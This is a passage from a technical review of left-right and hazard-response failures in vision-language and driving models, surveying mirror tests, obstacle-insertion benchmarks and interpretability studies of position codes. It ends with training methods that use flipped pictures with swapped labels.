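The highway study left open whether step-by-step reasoning would help with the exchange of LEFT and RIGHT. MirrorQA has related evidence that it may not. When the prompt told the model to adopt the subject's position, identify the body part and only then decide, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 59.5% to 59.0%, and the trained LLaVA dropped from 65.4% to 55.0%. One prompt on two models can't settle the matter, but it seems that a model may fail to take the subject's position correctly even when told to.

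### Organs on the wrong side

Scans complicate the test because a model may have learned where organs usually are. In most people, the liver is on the right and the stomach is on the left. Even before mirroring, a standard scan also shows the patient's right side on the viewer's left.

Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, tested whether models answer from the scan or from knowledge of anatomy. They randomly flipped and rotated 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions. They prompted the models to answer from the image and not from anatomy.

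Flipping the image reverses the correct yes-or-no answer to a left-right question of this form. Flips are a fair test here only because the question is about the picture, unlike the cases ruled out earlier, which were about the patient's body.

A model that answers from the organs' names alone says the same thing about a scan and its flip. It is then right about exactly one of the two, so it scores 50% on single scans and 0% on joint correctness. Wolf and colleagues report accuracy on single scans. They scored the same left-right answers twice, once against the picture and once against normal anatomy:

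| Model | Correct for the picture | Correct for normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 49.0% | 49.3% |

All four models scored at chance on what the picture showed, but 75.7% of GPT-4o's answers were correct for a normal body. The anatomical answer is correct for only one picture in each flipped pair. If GPT-4o's answers didn't depend on the scan and its replies were independent, it would therefore be expected to get both pictures right in at most 0.757 × 0.243, or about 18%, of pairs.

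In the second experiment, Wolf and colleagues placed letters, numbers or coloured dots on the two organs. When the question still named the organs, the marks raised GPT-4o's accuracy only to about 60%. When the question asked only about the marks, such as whether one letter was below or beside another, GPT-4o scored over 85% on the same kind of scan. Pixtral exceeded 75% with coloured dots. Both models could evidently locate the marks, but naming the organs made them worse at reporting their positions.

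Wolf and colleagues favour the explanation that the organ names call up learned anatomy, which overrides the image. But to a radiologist, "right" usually means the patient's right, so a question that names the liver may instead lead the model to use the patient's left and right rather than the picture's. Removing the names would remove that cue as well as the link to learned anatomy, and the instruction to rely on the image doesn't fully settle which meaning of "right" applies. Asking which organ is nearer the left edge of the picture would help separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, GPT-4o's answers mostly followed normal anatomy, which would be dangerous for a patient whose organs are not in the usual places.

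Neither explanation fits the results perfectly. As expected, GPT-4o and Pixtral did better than chance on the two arrangements in which the picture's left matches the patient's. But in the standard arrangement, where the two are reversed, a model answering purely from anatomy should do worse than chance on left-right questions. Wolf and colleagues report chance performance there, though their figure combines all four directions, so the questions about above and below may have hidden the effect.

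Llama 3.2 and Janus-Pro seem to have a more general weakness. Removing the names helped them less, and they still did poorly on plain white pictures containing only two marks, so unfamiliar medical images can't be their main problem.

### Which questions models pass

Models did best on questions about the picture itself, when they had no reason to assume where the objects or marks would be. Qwen3-VL-4B handled relations between everyday objects well, and GPT-4o could locate letters on a scan. Results were much worse when the answer depended on somebody else's left, or when the question named things that are usually found on a particular side. The closed models in these experiments were GPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released by 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones.

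This pattern suggests that the models may have failed the highway test because they used the screen's left and right instead of the car's. Reflecting a highway-env frame swaps its top and bottom but not its left and right, so a model that made this mistake would probably give the same answer for both frames and fail, even though the same mistake about a woman facing the camera would let it pass. The lane key in the local experiment should have prevented the mistake, if the models used it. The mistake can't easily explain why Gemma 4 never answered RIGHT in the rover experiment, because the camera there faced forward and the picture's left was also the rover's.

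## Mirror tests and hazard tests on robots, cars and ships

The models that failed to swap LEFT and RIGHT on the highway had no training in driving. A VLA, which has learned from many examples of a robot or car in action, might handle direction better and do more about the hazards it recognises. One study tested how VLAs handle direction, using a kind of reflection. Others, without using reflection, tested how cars and ships respond to hazards. Their results show whether the gap between seeing and acting is limited to left and right.

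### Reversing an unwanted turn

Suppose a robot is following a person down a corridor when a bump swings it to the left. The person is now to its right, so it should turn right. If the bump swings it to the right instead, it should turn left.

In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) built a mirror test from such pairs. They tested three VLAs trained to follow a person described in words: Uni-NaVid, LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA. In a simulator of building interiors, they replayed episodes in which a disturbance had turned the robot, then rendered each one again with the turn reversed. The turn kept its size, speed and timing, and every earlier frame was identical to the pixel. They used only moments when the model had not just commanded a turn, so that its own commands could not reveal the direction of the disturbance.

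This test reverses the robot's rotation but leaves the building unchanged, so the two final views show different parts of the room and are not mirror images of each other. The answer map still holds for the turn that brings the person back into view, but a wall or doorway on one side could sometimes justify a different response.

The table pools 1,366 turns from three collections of buildings, weighting each turn equally.

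| Model | Turned back both times | Turned further away both times | Did not swap sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| LightNav-0 | 48% | 9% | 43% |
| OmTrackVLA | 50% | 4% | 46% |

A robot that turns further away both times still switches the direction of its turn, so it would pass a test of action equivariance, as does the policy that steers into the lorry. Zlotnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the share of pairs in which the robot turned back and subtracting the share in which it turned further away. The result is 1 if the robot always turns back and −1 if it always turns further away.

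The score depended heavily on whether the robot could still see the person. When the person was in view in both versions, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 across the models and collections, which a robot can achieve by turning towards the person in the picture. When the person was out of view in both versions, the only clue was how the scene had shifted between frames, and the scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.23. Uni-NaVid's score was clearly negative in two of the three collections and LightNav-0's in one, so these models sometimes registered the side of the turn but went the wrong way. OmTrackVLA's score was clearly positive in one collection and close to zero in the others.

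The researchers repeated each original prediction and got the same result, so the swaps were not random variation. All three models swapped sides on 44% to 57% of the pairs, whereas none of the local highway models swapped more than 13% of its directional answers. This suggests that training models to act helps, at least while the target is visible. The evidence is weak because the rotation test included no prompted VLM, and turning towards a visible person is probably easier than finding a free lane.

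The failures out of view were costly. After a sudden turn that hid the person, the three models found the person again within 20 steps in 34% to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. A simple program that knew the true direction of the turn succeeded in 87% to 98%, using the same kinds of movement. When the program chose the direction by coin flip instead, it succeeded in 50% to 65%, and beat the model in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. (Both versions of the program also knew when the turn had happened and how large it was, which the models had to work out.)

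### Seeing an obstacle and not braking for it

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested, without using reflection, whether a model that recognises a hazard also brakes for it. Braking needs no choice between left and right, so a failure to brake for a recognised hazard would show that the gap is wider than the highway study could reveal. Its main subject was Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA from NVIDIA that writes out its reasoning and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds.

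The test used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear classifier could use the model's internal representation of the images to distinguish scenes with an obstacle from those without, with an AUC of 0.998. This means it would rank a random scene with an obstacle above a random one without 99.8% of the time. But 58.1% of the model's plans entered the space occupied by the obstacle at one group of six sites, and 65.0% at another six.

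Cercola and colleagues tested whether the failures occurred because the model could not plan a hard stop or because the obstacle was too close for any stop to work. They gave the planning process the obstacle's exact position and pushed each plan towards stopping short of it, without changing the network's weights. At the first group of sites, the share of plans entering the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining failures involved obstacles only 8 metres away. The model could therefore plan a hard stop, and most of the original failures were avoidable.

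A single plan can also be misleading, because a car replans as it drives and might brake later. The researchers therefore let the model drive through reconstructions of recorded roads where a car ahead stopped. In 24 of these scenes, the model had to brake to avoid a collision. It slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13 of them, compared with none when it was given the exact position.

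To see what the plans depended on, they removed one input at a time from recordings of real driving. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. For sideways movement, the cameras had much more influence relative to the motion record. This is almost the reverse of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's behavior on the highway, where its actions followed the distance to the car ahead but never included RIGHT. The gap between seeing and acting therefore isn't limited to left and right, and training a model to act may shift the gap from sideways movement to movement along the road.

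Correct reasoning didn't lead to correct driving plans either. When the researchers turned a stopped car from lengthways to sideways across the lane, the share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. They treat this only as supporting evidence because turning the car also changed the image.

The classifier result shows that information about the obstacle was present in the network, but not that the network used it. All of the hazards were synthetic.

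Two other driving models responded poorly. Senna, which names a driving decision, chose to slow down or stop 12% of the time whether or not there was a hazard. VaVAM, which plans a path from video, reacted more by moving sideways, but it left the drivable surface on most of its drives. When the researchers fed it the same frame repeatedly instead of a video, its plans became too short to reach the obstacle, so none entered the obstacle's space. A score based only on avoiding obstacles rewards these short plans, much as highway-env rewarded the policy that always answered SLOW.

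### Pedestrians added to real roads

Simulated obstacles might look unfamiliar to a model trained on real cameras, so *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses edited images from 4,273 real driving situations, again without reflection. Each edit adds a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car at a point that the front of the recording car reached between half a second and two seconds later. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow change, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited images must come from the object.

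They checked both plans against the inserted object, including the plan the model made without seeing it. Suppose 30% of the plans made on the original road happen to be safe, and 40% of those made on the edited road are. The model's reaction then added 10 percentage points. This comparison distinguishes a reaction to the object from general caution, which would make both sets of plans equally safe.

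The researchers tested four VLAs and two world-action models, which are built on video generators instead of VLMs. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 when a standing pedestrian was two seconds away. Its reaction added 35.7 points, but 62.0% of its plans were still unsafe. AutoVLA often did not react. With a crossing pedestrian, 34.9% of its plans stayed within an average of 5 centimetres of the plan for the empty road.

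Leaving out the cases where even hard braking would not have prevented a collision barely changed the results. The image editing does not explain the collisions either, since an ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects visible to the front camera. The researchers also gave three of the models unedited photographs of real stationary cars and altered only the reported speed. When the collision was 1.5 seconds away, gentle to moderate braking would have prevented it, but at most 1% of the plans were safe.

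When a pedestrian was in the way, Alpamayo 1.5 and the newer Alpamayo 2 usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but then planned too little braking. With stationary cars, they often failed to recognise the danger. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in 24%.

ReCogDrive gives the most direct evidence on whether training to act helps, because its developers released a version from each training stage. The first is a VLM trained on driving tasks, including predicting the car's path. The second was also trained to imitate human drivers, and the third was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving scores.

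| Version of ReCogDrive | Score on ordinary driving | Safety added by reacting to a stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| VLM trained on driving tasks | 84.1 | 10.4 points |
| After imitation | 86.5 | 4.9 points |
| After reinforcement | 90.8 | 3.3 points |

The reactions in the table are for cars travelling below 20 kilometres an hour, two seconds from collision. At each stage, the models drove better on ordinary roads but reacted less to the obstacle. The first two versions also use different components to produce the path, so imitation may not explain all of the largest drop. The pattern still makes sense because ordinary driving contains few emergencies, so a model can score well on it without learning to handle them.

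Theodoridis and colleagues greatly improved the imitation version's reactions by training it further on edited scenes, with target paths that braked before the obstacle. They also included scenes with the object beside the car's path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for any inserted object. After only 276 training steps, the average safety added by its reactions rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while its score on ordinary driving fell from 86.2 to 86.0. It also braked for animals, which had not appeared in the edited training scenes. However, the test scores one plan at a time, so it doesn't measure how the retrained model would behave over a whole drive.

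### Choosing a path in a harbour

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, found a related gap in prompted VLMs at sea, also without using reflection. Their system chooses a safe action for a small autonomous vessel while it waits for a human operator to take over. It draws numbered paths on a camera image, only over open water, and the VLM picks one or chooses to stay in place. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes showing a divers' flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign.

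GPT-5 had the best awareness score, 0.866, at its medium and high reasoning settings. It also had the best rate of acceptable manoeuvres, 0.68 (27 of 40 scenes), at its low setting. A manoeuvre counted as acceptable if at least 60% of the human raters accepted it.

The difference between the two figures does not measure the gap between seeing and acting, because the scores come from different settings of the model and use different scales. Another language model awarded the awareness score by comparing the VLM's text with a human description, and it could give partial credit. A quarter of the awareness score also depended on the action the text recommended, so the score does not measure perception alone.

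GPT-5 at its minimal setting allows a somewhat fairer comparison. It scored 0.833 for awareness and 0.86 for the action it recommended in words, but it picked an acceptable path in only 60% of scenes. Christensen and colleagues point out that choosing one numbered path is a stricter task than recommending a sensible action such as keeping clear. Some of the wrong choices probably also resulted from missed hazards, since the models often overlooked the divers' flag.

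With 40 scenes, the 95% interval for the best acceptance rate is 0.52 to 0.80. Always taking the path furthest to starboard (the vessel's right) was acceptable in half of the scenes, but was among the raters' preferred choices in only 13%. A model with a fixed bias to starboard could therefore look moderately competent. Mirroring the scenes would help expose this bias, except where two powered ships meet head-on. The rules of navigation require both ships to turn to starboard, so the correct turn is the same in the mirrored scene.

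### What each kind of test misses

In the motorway coordinates, with x ahead and y to the left, reflection turns a path (x(t), y(t)) over time t into (x(t), −y(t)). A car that drives straight through a pedestrian has y(t) = 0 throughout, so its path is its own reflection and it passes the mirror test. Braking too late changes x(t), which reflection doesn't affect, so a mirror test also can't detect late braking if the car brakes equally late in both pictures.

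Adding an obstacle tests x(t) directly, but it can miss a bias in steering. If a model always swerves left and the left lane is free, it avoids the obstacle and the test records the swerve as a good reaction. A test that measures only braking won't detect the bias, whichever lane is free.

| Fault | Mirror test | Adding an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight into the obstacle | missed | detected |
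| Brakes too late on both roads | missed | detected |
| Always swerves left | detected | missed if the left lane is free |
| Always swerves into the blocked lane | missed | detected |
| Brakes whether or not there is an obstacle | missed | detected if the tester compares both plans |

A tester can easily combine the two tests by reflecting two pictures of a road, one with an obstacle and one without, to get four pictures. Comparing the pictures with and without the obstacle shows whether the model reacts to it, and comparing each picture with its reflection shows whether its reaction uses the correct side. None of the three hazard studies did this.

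Tests that move an object instead of reflecting the scene suit robots with only one arm. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* includes such a test, in which moving the target object should change the path of the robot's hand by a roughly proportional amount. The test measures the distance between the original and new paths but not the direction of the change, so a robot can still pass if the object moves 10 centimetres to the left and the hand's path shifts 10 centimetres to the right.

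### Do mirror violations predict failure?

*SymBridge* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims that a mirror test's score predicts how often a robot fails at real tasks. It measured how strongly the actions of OpenVLA, an open VLA, violated mirror consistency on each of 12 tabletop tasks, then compared these scores with how often a real two-armed robot failed at each task. The scores accounted for 74% of the variation in failure rates between tasks (R² = 0.74), compared with 22% for a measure of lighting and 34% for a measure of noise in the contact between objects.

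Task difficulty might cause both mirror violations and failures. *SymBridge* therefore also fitted a regression with eight predictors, including whether the task needed both arms, and found that mirror violations still had the strongest association. But eight predictors and 12 tasks leave only three degrees of freedom, too few to separate the effects reliably. Predicting each task from the other 11 gave an R² of 0.69, which suggests that no single task produced the result, but doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause. *SymBridge* explicitly does not conclude that the violations cause the failures. The posted version still has a placeholder for the link to its data, so other researchers can't yet check the result.

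## Where in the model left and right are lost

A mirror test can't show where in a model the link between an object's side and the answer breaks. To find the break, researchers edit one stage of the model at a time, or copy internal values from its run on a photograph into its run on the mirrored version.

### Patches and position codes

A VLM's image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, a step called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted average of information from other patches. The weights depend on how well the vectors match, and nothing in this calculation depends on where the patches were in the picture. Without separate information about position, the encoder would treat a cup to the left of a plate and a cup to the right of it as the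 same collection of patches.

Encoders therefore give each patch a position code. InternVL3 adds a learned vector for each place in the grid before the first block. In every block, before attention compares the patches' vectors, Qwen2.5-VL rotates each vector by angles proportional to its patch's row and column. For patches in columns m and n, the column positions affect the comparison only through the difference m − n.

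An encoder still has to learn to use these codes. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) studied how very small models learn to do this. Each image was a row of ten pixels, mostly empty, with numbers standing for objects. A caption might state that object 17 was to the left of object 19. They used the training method behind CLIP, a widely used model that learns to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The models learned the relation and applied it to pairs of objects they had never seen together, if training included enough different objects. Varying the objects' positions helped much less.

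The simplest of these encoders summarises the whole row in one vector, which is roughly a weighted average of the two objects' vectors. If both objects have the same weight, the summary is the same in either order. If the object on the left has weight 0.3 and the one on the right has weight 0.7, the summary is 0.3v₁₇ + 0.7v₁₉ in one order and 0.7v₁₇ + 0.3v₁₉ in the other, so a later stage can tell the two orders apart.

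The trained encoder did something very similar. Some parts of its attention favoured the object further right, and others favoured the object further left. Yamamoto and colleagues split the attention score into terms for content and position, and found one term that rose steadily along the row. When they removed the position codes' contribution to that term, accuracy on left and right fell to about 50%, although the model still recognised which objects were present.

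The same mechanism appears on grids of four by four pixels and in a small model that generates text, but it has not yet been found in models trained on photographs. The text encoder can also be where the model fails. When captions used both "left of" and "right of", an encoder with one layer failed to learn that "A is left of B" and "B is right of A" are equivalent, but one with two layers succeeded.

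### Mirroring the position codes alone

An ordinary flip changes several things at once: the pixels inside each patch, the encoder's position codes, and the order in which the patches reach the language model. The experiments in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* changed them separately. In the main one, the researchers left every pixel in place and renumbered the encoder's columns, so that column w in a grid of W columns became W − 1 − w. The difference between two columns then becomes

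(W − 1 − m) − (W − 1 − n) = −(m − n),

so a patch three columns to the right of another now counts as three columns to its left.

The experiments used 383 left-right questions about photographs from the CV-Bench benchmark. The last two rows of the table cover only questions the model answered correctly for both the photograph and its real flip. The second row is calculated from the number of those questions.

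| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the photograph | 73.1% | 90.1% | 72.1% | 93.2% |
| Correct on the photograph and its flip | 48.6% | 85.4% | 63.7% | 89.8% |
| Same answer to both | 46.0% | 8.6% | 19.8% | 6.3% |
| Answer changed after mirroring the encoder's columns | 83.3% | 95.4% | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| Answer changed after mirroring the language model's columns | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

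The first three rows are an ordinary mirror test, and two of the models do well on it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to both pictures on only 8.6% of questions. A compressed version of this model steered only once on the highway, but that failure can't mean it is unable to tell left from right in general.

Mirroring the encoder's columns produced the same answer as actually flipping the picture on 84% to 93% of the 383 questions, depending on the model. The edit mainly affected left and right, changing only 3% to 8% of answers about up and down. The reverse experiment gave a similar result. When the researchers flipped the pixels but restored the original column numbers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a different answer from the one it gave for the flipped picture on 84.1% of questions.

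Qwen2.5-VL-3B is harder to interpret because it is biased toward answering "left". It answered "left" for 71.0% of the photographs, although that was correct for only 47.8%. This bias accounts for most of the 46% of questions on which both pictures got the same answer. Mirroring the model's columns changed every "right" answer to "left" but only 62.2% of the "left" answers to "right". Reversing the order of the options did not remove the bias, so it is toward the word "left" rather than its place in the list.

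### How much of the change is direction?

With only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer counts as a reversal. The researchers therefore also rearranged the columns in ways other than mirroring. Random rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer more often than those that kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points. Those that kept the order still changed 17% to 44% of answers, so some of the effect of mirroring must come from disruption.

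Another control shifted all the columns sideways by half the width of the picture, wrapping those that went past one edge around to the other. It changed 78% to 84% of answers, nearly as many as mirroring did. Suppose the grid has eight columns, numbered 0 to 7, with a cup in column 1 and a plate in column 3. Mirroring moves them to columns 6 and 4, which reverses their order. The shift moves them to columns 5 and 7, which keeps their order but puts both in the right half of the picture. A model that used only the half the cup was in would therefore change its answer. The experiment could not distinguish this shortcut from a real comparison of the two objects.

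Questions with four options give a stricter test, because a disrupted model can also answer "on" or "under". On What'sUp, a set of photographs of objects in controlled arrangements, mirroring the columns switched 72% to 95% of the correctly paired answers to the opposite side. When random rearrangements changed a Qwen model's answer, the new answer was the opposite side only 3% to 39% of the time, usually less than the one in three expected by chance. But the half-width shift switched answers to the opposite side about as often as mirroring here too.

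Among the other tasks, mirroring the columns had its larger effects on locating and counting objects. When asked to draw a box around an object described by its side, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same box as it did for a real flip in 57% of cases with the edit, compared with 4% without it. This is good evidence that the edit reversed the layout inside the model. But the edit also cut the model's counting accuracy by 18 points, which a real flip did not, so it damages the model's internal picture as well as mirroring it.

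In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nearly all of the effect came from the four of the encoder's 32 blocks in which every patch can attend to every other. Mirroring the column codes in those four blocks changed as many answers as mirroring them in all 32, and the last block alone accounted for about three quarters of the effect. This shows where the codes affect the output, but the model may represent direction earlier.

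### On the highway, left is up

In highway-env's overhead frames, the driver's left is at the top, so the position codes for rows separate the lanes. The same models are much less reliable with rows than with columns.

| Correct on the photograph and its flip | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right questions, horizontal flip | 49% | 85% | 64% | 90% |
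| Up-down questions, vertical flip | 33% | 65% | 36% | 73% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly for 90% of the original photographs on both kinds of question, so the gap comes from the flipped photographs. Mirroring the encoder's rows also changed only 46% to 70% of the correctly paired up-down answers, and random guessing between two options would change about half.

Upside-down photographs are unusual, and a model may have learned that lamps usually hang above tables. Neither problem applies to coloured rectangles on a road seen from above, so the row results may understate how well the models would handle a highway frame. They are still a reason not to assume that a model's skill with left and right in photographs carries over to such a frame.

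### One vector for a whole picture

Some systems reduce the whole picture to a single vector, a step called pooling. For example, an image search engine built on CLIP compares this vector with a caption's vector and returns the highest-scoring pictures. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested whether such scores can be used to identify which of two mirrored photographs a caption describes.

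Their argument starts by splitting a photograph's vector into two parts. If z is the vector for the photograph and z′ the vector for its flip, let

z⁺ = ½(z + z′) and z⁻ = ½(z − z′).

The photograph's vector is then z⁺ + z⁻, and the flip's is z⁺ − z⁻. The score for a caption with vector t is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their entries in pairs and adding up the results. Subtracting the flip's score from the photograph's gives

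⟨z, t⟩ − ⟨z′, t⟩ = 2⟨z⁻, t⟩.

The shared part, z⁺, cancels out of the difference between the two scores. For example, if the photograph's vector is (3, 1) and the flip's is (3, −1), then z⁺ is (3, 0) and z⁻ is (0, 1). A caption with vector (2, 0) gives both pictures a score of 6, while a caption with vector (2, 1) gives them 7 and 5. A caption can score one picture higher than the other only if its vector has a component along z⁻.

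The test used ten CLIP-style encoders and photographs from What'sUp. Each comparison was run with the correct caption and again with the opposite one, because an encoder may be biased toward unflipped photographs regardless of the caption. One encoder chose the unflipped photograph 63.1% of the time with the correct caption and 62.1% with the opposite one, so the caption made little difference. After correction for this bias, all ten encoders were at chance, with scores between 0.471 and 0.510.

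A simple classifier trained on z⁻ could still tell which side the object was on, with 77% to 99% accuracy. But the captions' vectors were almost at right angles to the direction the classifier used, so the object's side barely affected the score. Searching a million captions per encoder for better wording helped only one of the ten encoders.

In other pictures, pooling lost the information. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement by quarter turns, keeping each object upright. From the pooled vector, a classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but for nine of the ten encoders it could not tell which object was on which side. The patch vectors still contained this information. A fixed formula that weights each patch by its position identified the full arrangement 81% to 99% of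 the time.

The pooled vector may have done better on the What'sUp photographs because only one object moves between them, which changes which places are occupied. In the pasted pictures, the two objects swap sides, so the same two places stay occupied and the vector has to record which object is in each.

It is unclear how far training can fix this. Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023), in *What's left can't be right*, reported that synthetic examples can teach these encoders left and right, and that this helps on natural images. According to Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, scores rose from 49% to 56–57%. When they trained 24 CLIP models from scratch, some with a true spatial relation in every caption, the models stayed at chance. The vectors for "left" and "right" captions remained nearly identical, probably because the two words appear in the same contexts and the training method never requires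 the model to distinguish them. Yamamoto and colleagues' tiny models did learn the distinction, but they were trained on captions that described only objects and their order.

### From patches to words

VLMs such as Qwen2.5-VL avoid the pooling problem because their language model receives the patches' vectors as a sequence. However, *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes part of VLMs' spatial weakness to flattening a two-dimensional picture into a one-dimensional sequence, and part to CLIP-style encoders.

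The position-code experiments gave little evidence that the language model gets left and right from the patch sequence. As the earlier table shows, mirroring the model's column numbers changed at most 2.5% of answers. This is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL, because those numbers barely affect its calculations, but InternVL3 depends on them far more and gave much the same result. Reversing the order of the patches within each row changed at most 2.9%. When the researchers removed the encoder's column codes, left-right accuracy fell to between 48% and 50%. Mirroring both the order and the numbers then changed about 30% of the few answers that were still correct for both pictures, so the language model may have a weak backup way to tell left from right. Training on flattened pictures could still make models worse at spatial tasks.

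Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, followed direction through the language model itself. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image with the same question. At a chosen layer, they replaced some of the first run's internal values, called activations, with those from the second, and let the first run continue. They then measured how far the answer had moved:

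shift = (P_original − P_swapped) / (P_original − P_mirrored),

where each P is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. If that probability is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirror image and 0.5 after the replacement, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or one half.

Replacing the activations for the image patches shifted the answer strongly in the early layers but had little effect in later layers, where replacing the text activations shifted it strongly instead. In a narrow band of middle layers, replacing the activations at the words naming the objects was enough to shift the answer. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model attaches each object's location to its name and then works with the words. Salazar and colleagues ran similar experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B and also found that the model reads spatial relations from the words of the question.

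To isolate this location signal, Kang and colleagues placed objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid and recorded the activations at the object's name. They subtracted the object's average activation over all the cells, which left the part that depended on location. They then added the signal for one side to a word's activations and subtracted the signal for the other. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of just under 65% of left-right judgements. Random changes of the same size reversed 29.5%, so the signal does affect the judgements, but a good part of the raw effect comes from disturbing the model.

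Kang and colleagues also used the location signal to study mistakes by two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2-11B. When either model answered incorrectly, the signal at the objects' names tended to be wrong too, which suggests that the later layers were correctly using a wrong location. LLaVA seemed to fail at finding the object, because on questions it got wrong, blurring the object had less effect than blurring somewhere else. Llama seemed to fail when information passed from the image to the words. Kang and colleagues call these diagnoses preliminary.

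The newer models often made a different kind of mistake. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* swapped the two objects in each question that a model had got wrong. The answer stayed the same for 64% to 93% of these errors, depending on the model and question type. For example, a model would answer that the cup is to the left of the plate and also that the plate is to the left of the cup. It may have failed to connect the relation to the correct object, failed to find one of the objects, or based its answer on where the object named first was in the picture.

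### Three explanations for the highway failures

These studies offer possible reasons why a model would answer LEFT for both an image of a road and its reflection, but none of them examined a model while it chose an evasive action.

The model may not encode direction in a usable form. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's pasted pictures are the clearest case, but they concern pooled vectors, which the highway models don't rely on. Lane spacing is more relevant to those models. Lanes 3.5 metres apart are about 19 pixels apart in a default highway-env frame, and Qwen2.5-VL gives its language model one vector for each 28-by-28-pixel square, so cars in neighbouring lanes could share a vector. The six local models received enlarged frames, which should have reduced this problem, and the photograph results show that some of the same model families encode left and right well.

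Other results also suggest that models encode direction without using it properly. CLIP-style encoders represented which side an object was on, but their scores did not depend on it. Another experiment on position codes swapped encoders between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder, a version with extra spatial training that scored 8.0 points higher. SpatialLadder's language model with the original encoder scored 9.2 points above the original model, whereas SpatialLadder's encoder with the original language model scored 4.1 points below it. In that one case, at least, the original encoder already supplied enough information for the gain. The driving model whose plans ran into obstacles that a classifier could detect in its activations shows a similar gap for hazards. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also used the road's layout in its highway answers, but applied the wrong rule.

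Left and right may also be lost when a habit overrides what the model has encoded. In the best example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93.2% of wrong answers to left-right questions matched the model's answer to a blank picture, compared with 62.5% of correct ones. InternVL3-2B showed no such difference, so habit doesn't explain every model's errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B never answered RIGHT on the highway, which also looks like a habit. That habit affects which word the model uses for going around, not whether it reacts.

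A simple equation can combine these explanations. Let L be the model's preference for LEFT over RIGHT, measured as the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and suppose L = s + b. The signal s comes from the layout and changes sign when the road is reflected, while the habit b stays the same. The preference is then s + b on the original road and −s + b on the reflection, so the answers swap only if s is larger in magnitude than b. Averaging the two preferences gives b, and half their difference gives s.

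Suppose L is 3 on the original road and 1 on the reflection. The model prefers LEFT both times because its bias toward LEFT (b = 2) outweighs its correct signal (s = 1). If L is 2 on both roads, s is zero, and the side the free lane is on has no effect on the choice. A researcher would then have to look inside the model, for example by training a classifier on its activations, to find out whether it encoded the free lane at all. Computing b and s takes only the probabilities of the two words on mirror pairs, which anyone running an open model can read.

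## Training and design methods that enforce the swap

If a model's bias toward answering LEFT outweighs its signal from the layout, its answers will swap when the image is mirrored only if the signal gets stronger or the bias gets weaker. Training on mirror pairs can do both. Combining the model's answers to an image and its mirror image removes the bias without any training, but doesn't strengthen the signal. The methods range from extra training examples, which only make the swap more likely, to designs that guarantee it.

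### Flipped pictures with swapped labels

The simplest method is to flip some of the training pictures and apply the answer map to their labels. For example, flipping a motorway picture labelled LEFT gives a second picture labelled RIGHT. This requires no new photographs and no change to the model.

Flipping pictures without swapping their labels harms training. Suppose the original road and its reflection appear equally often in the training data, and a program flips a share q of the pictures without changing the labels. The picture of the original road then carries the label LEFT in a share 1 − q of its appearances and RIGHT in the rest. At q = ½ the labels split evenly, so the model learns to ignore which side the lorry is on and can do no better than guess.

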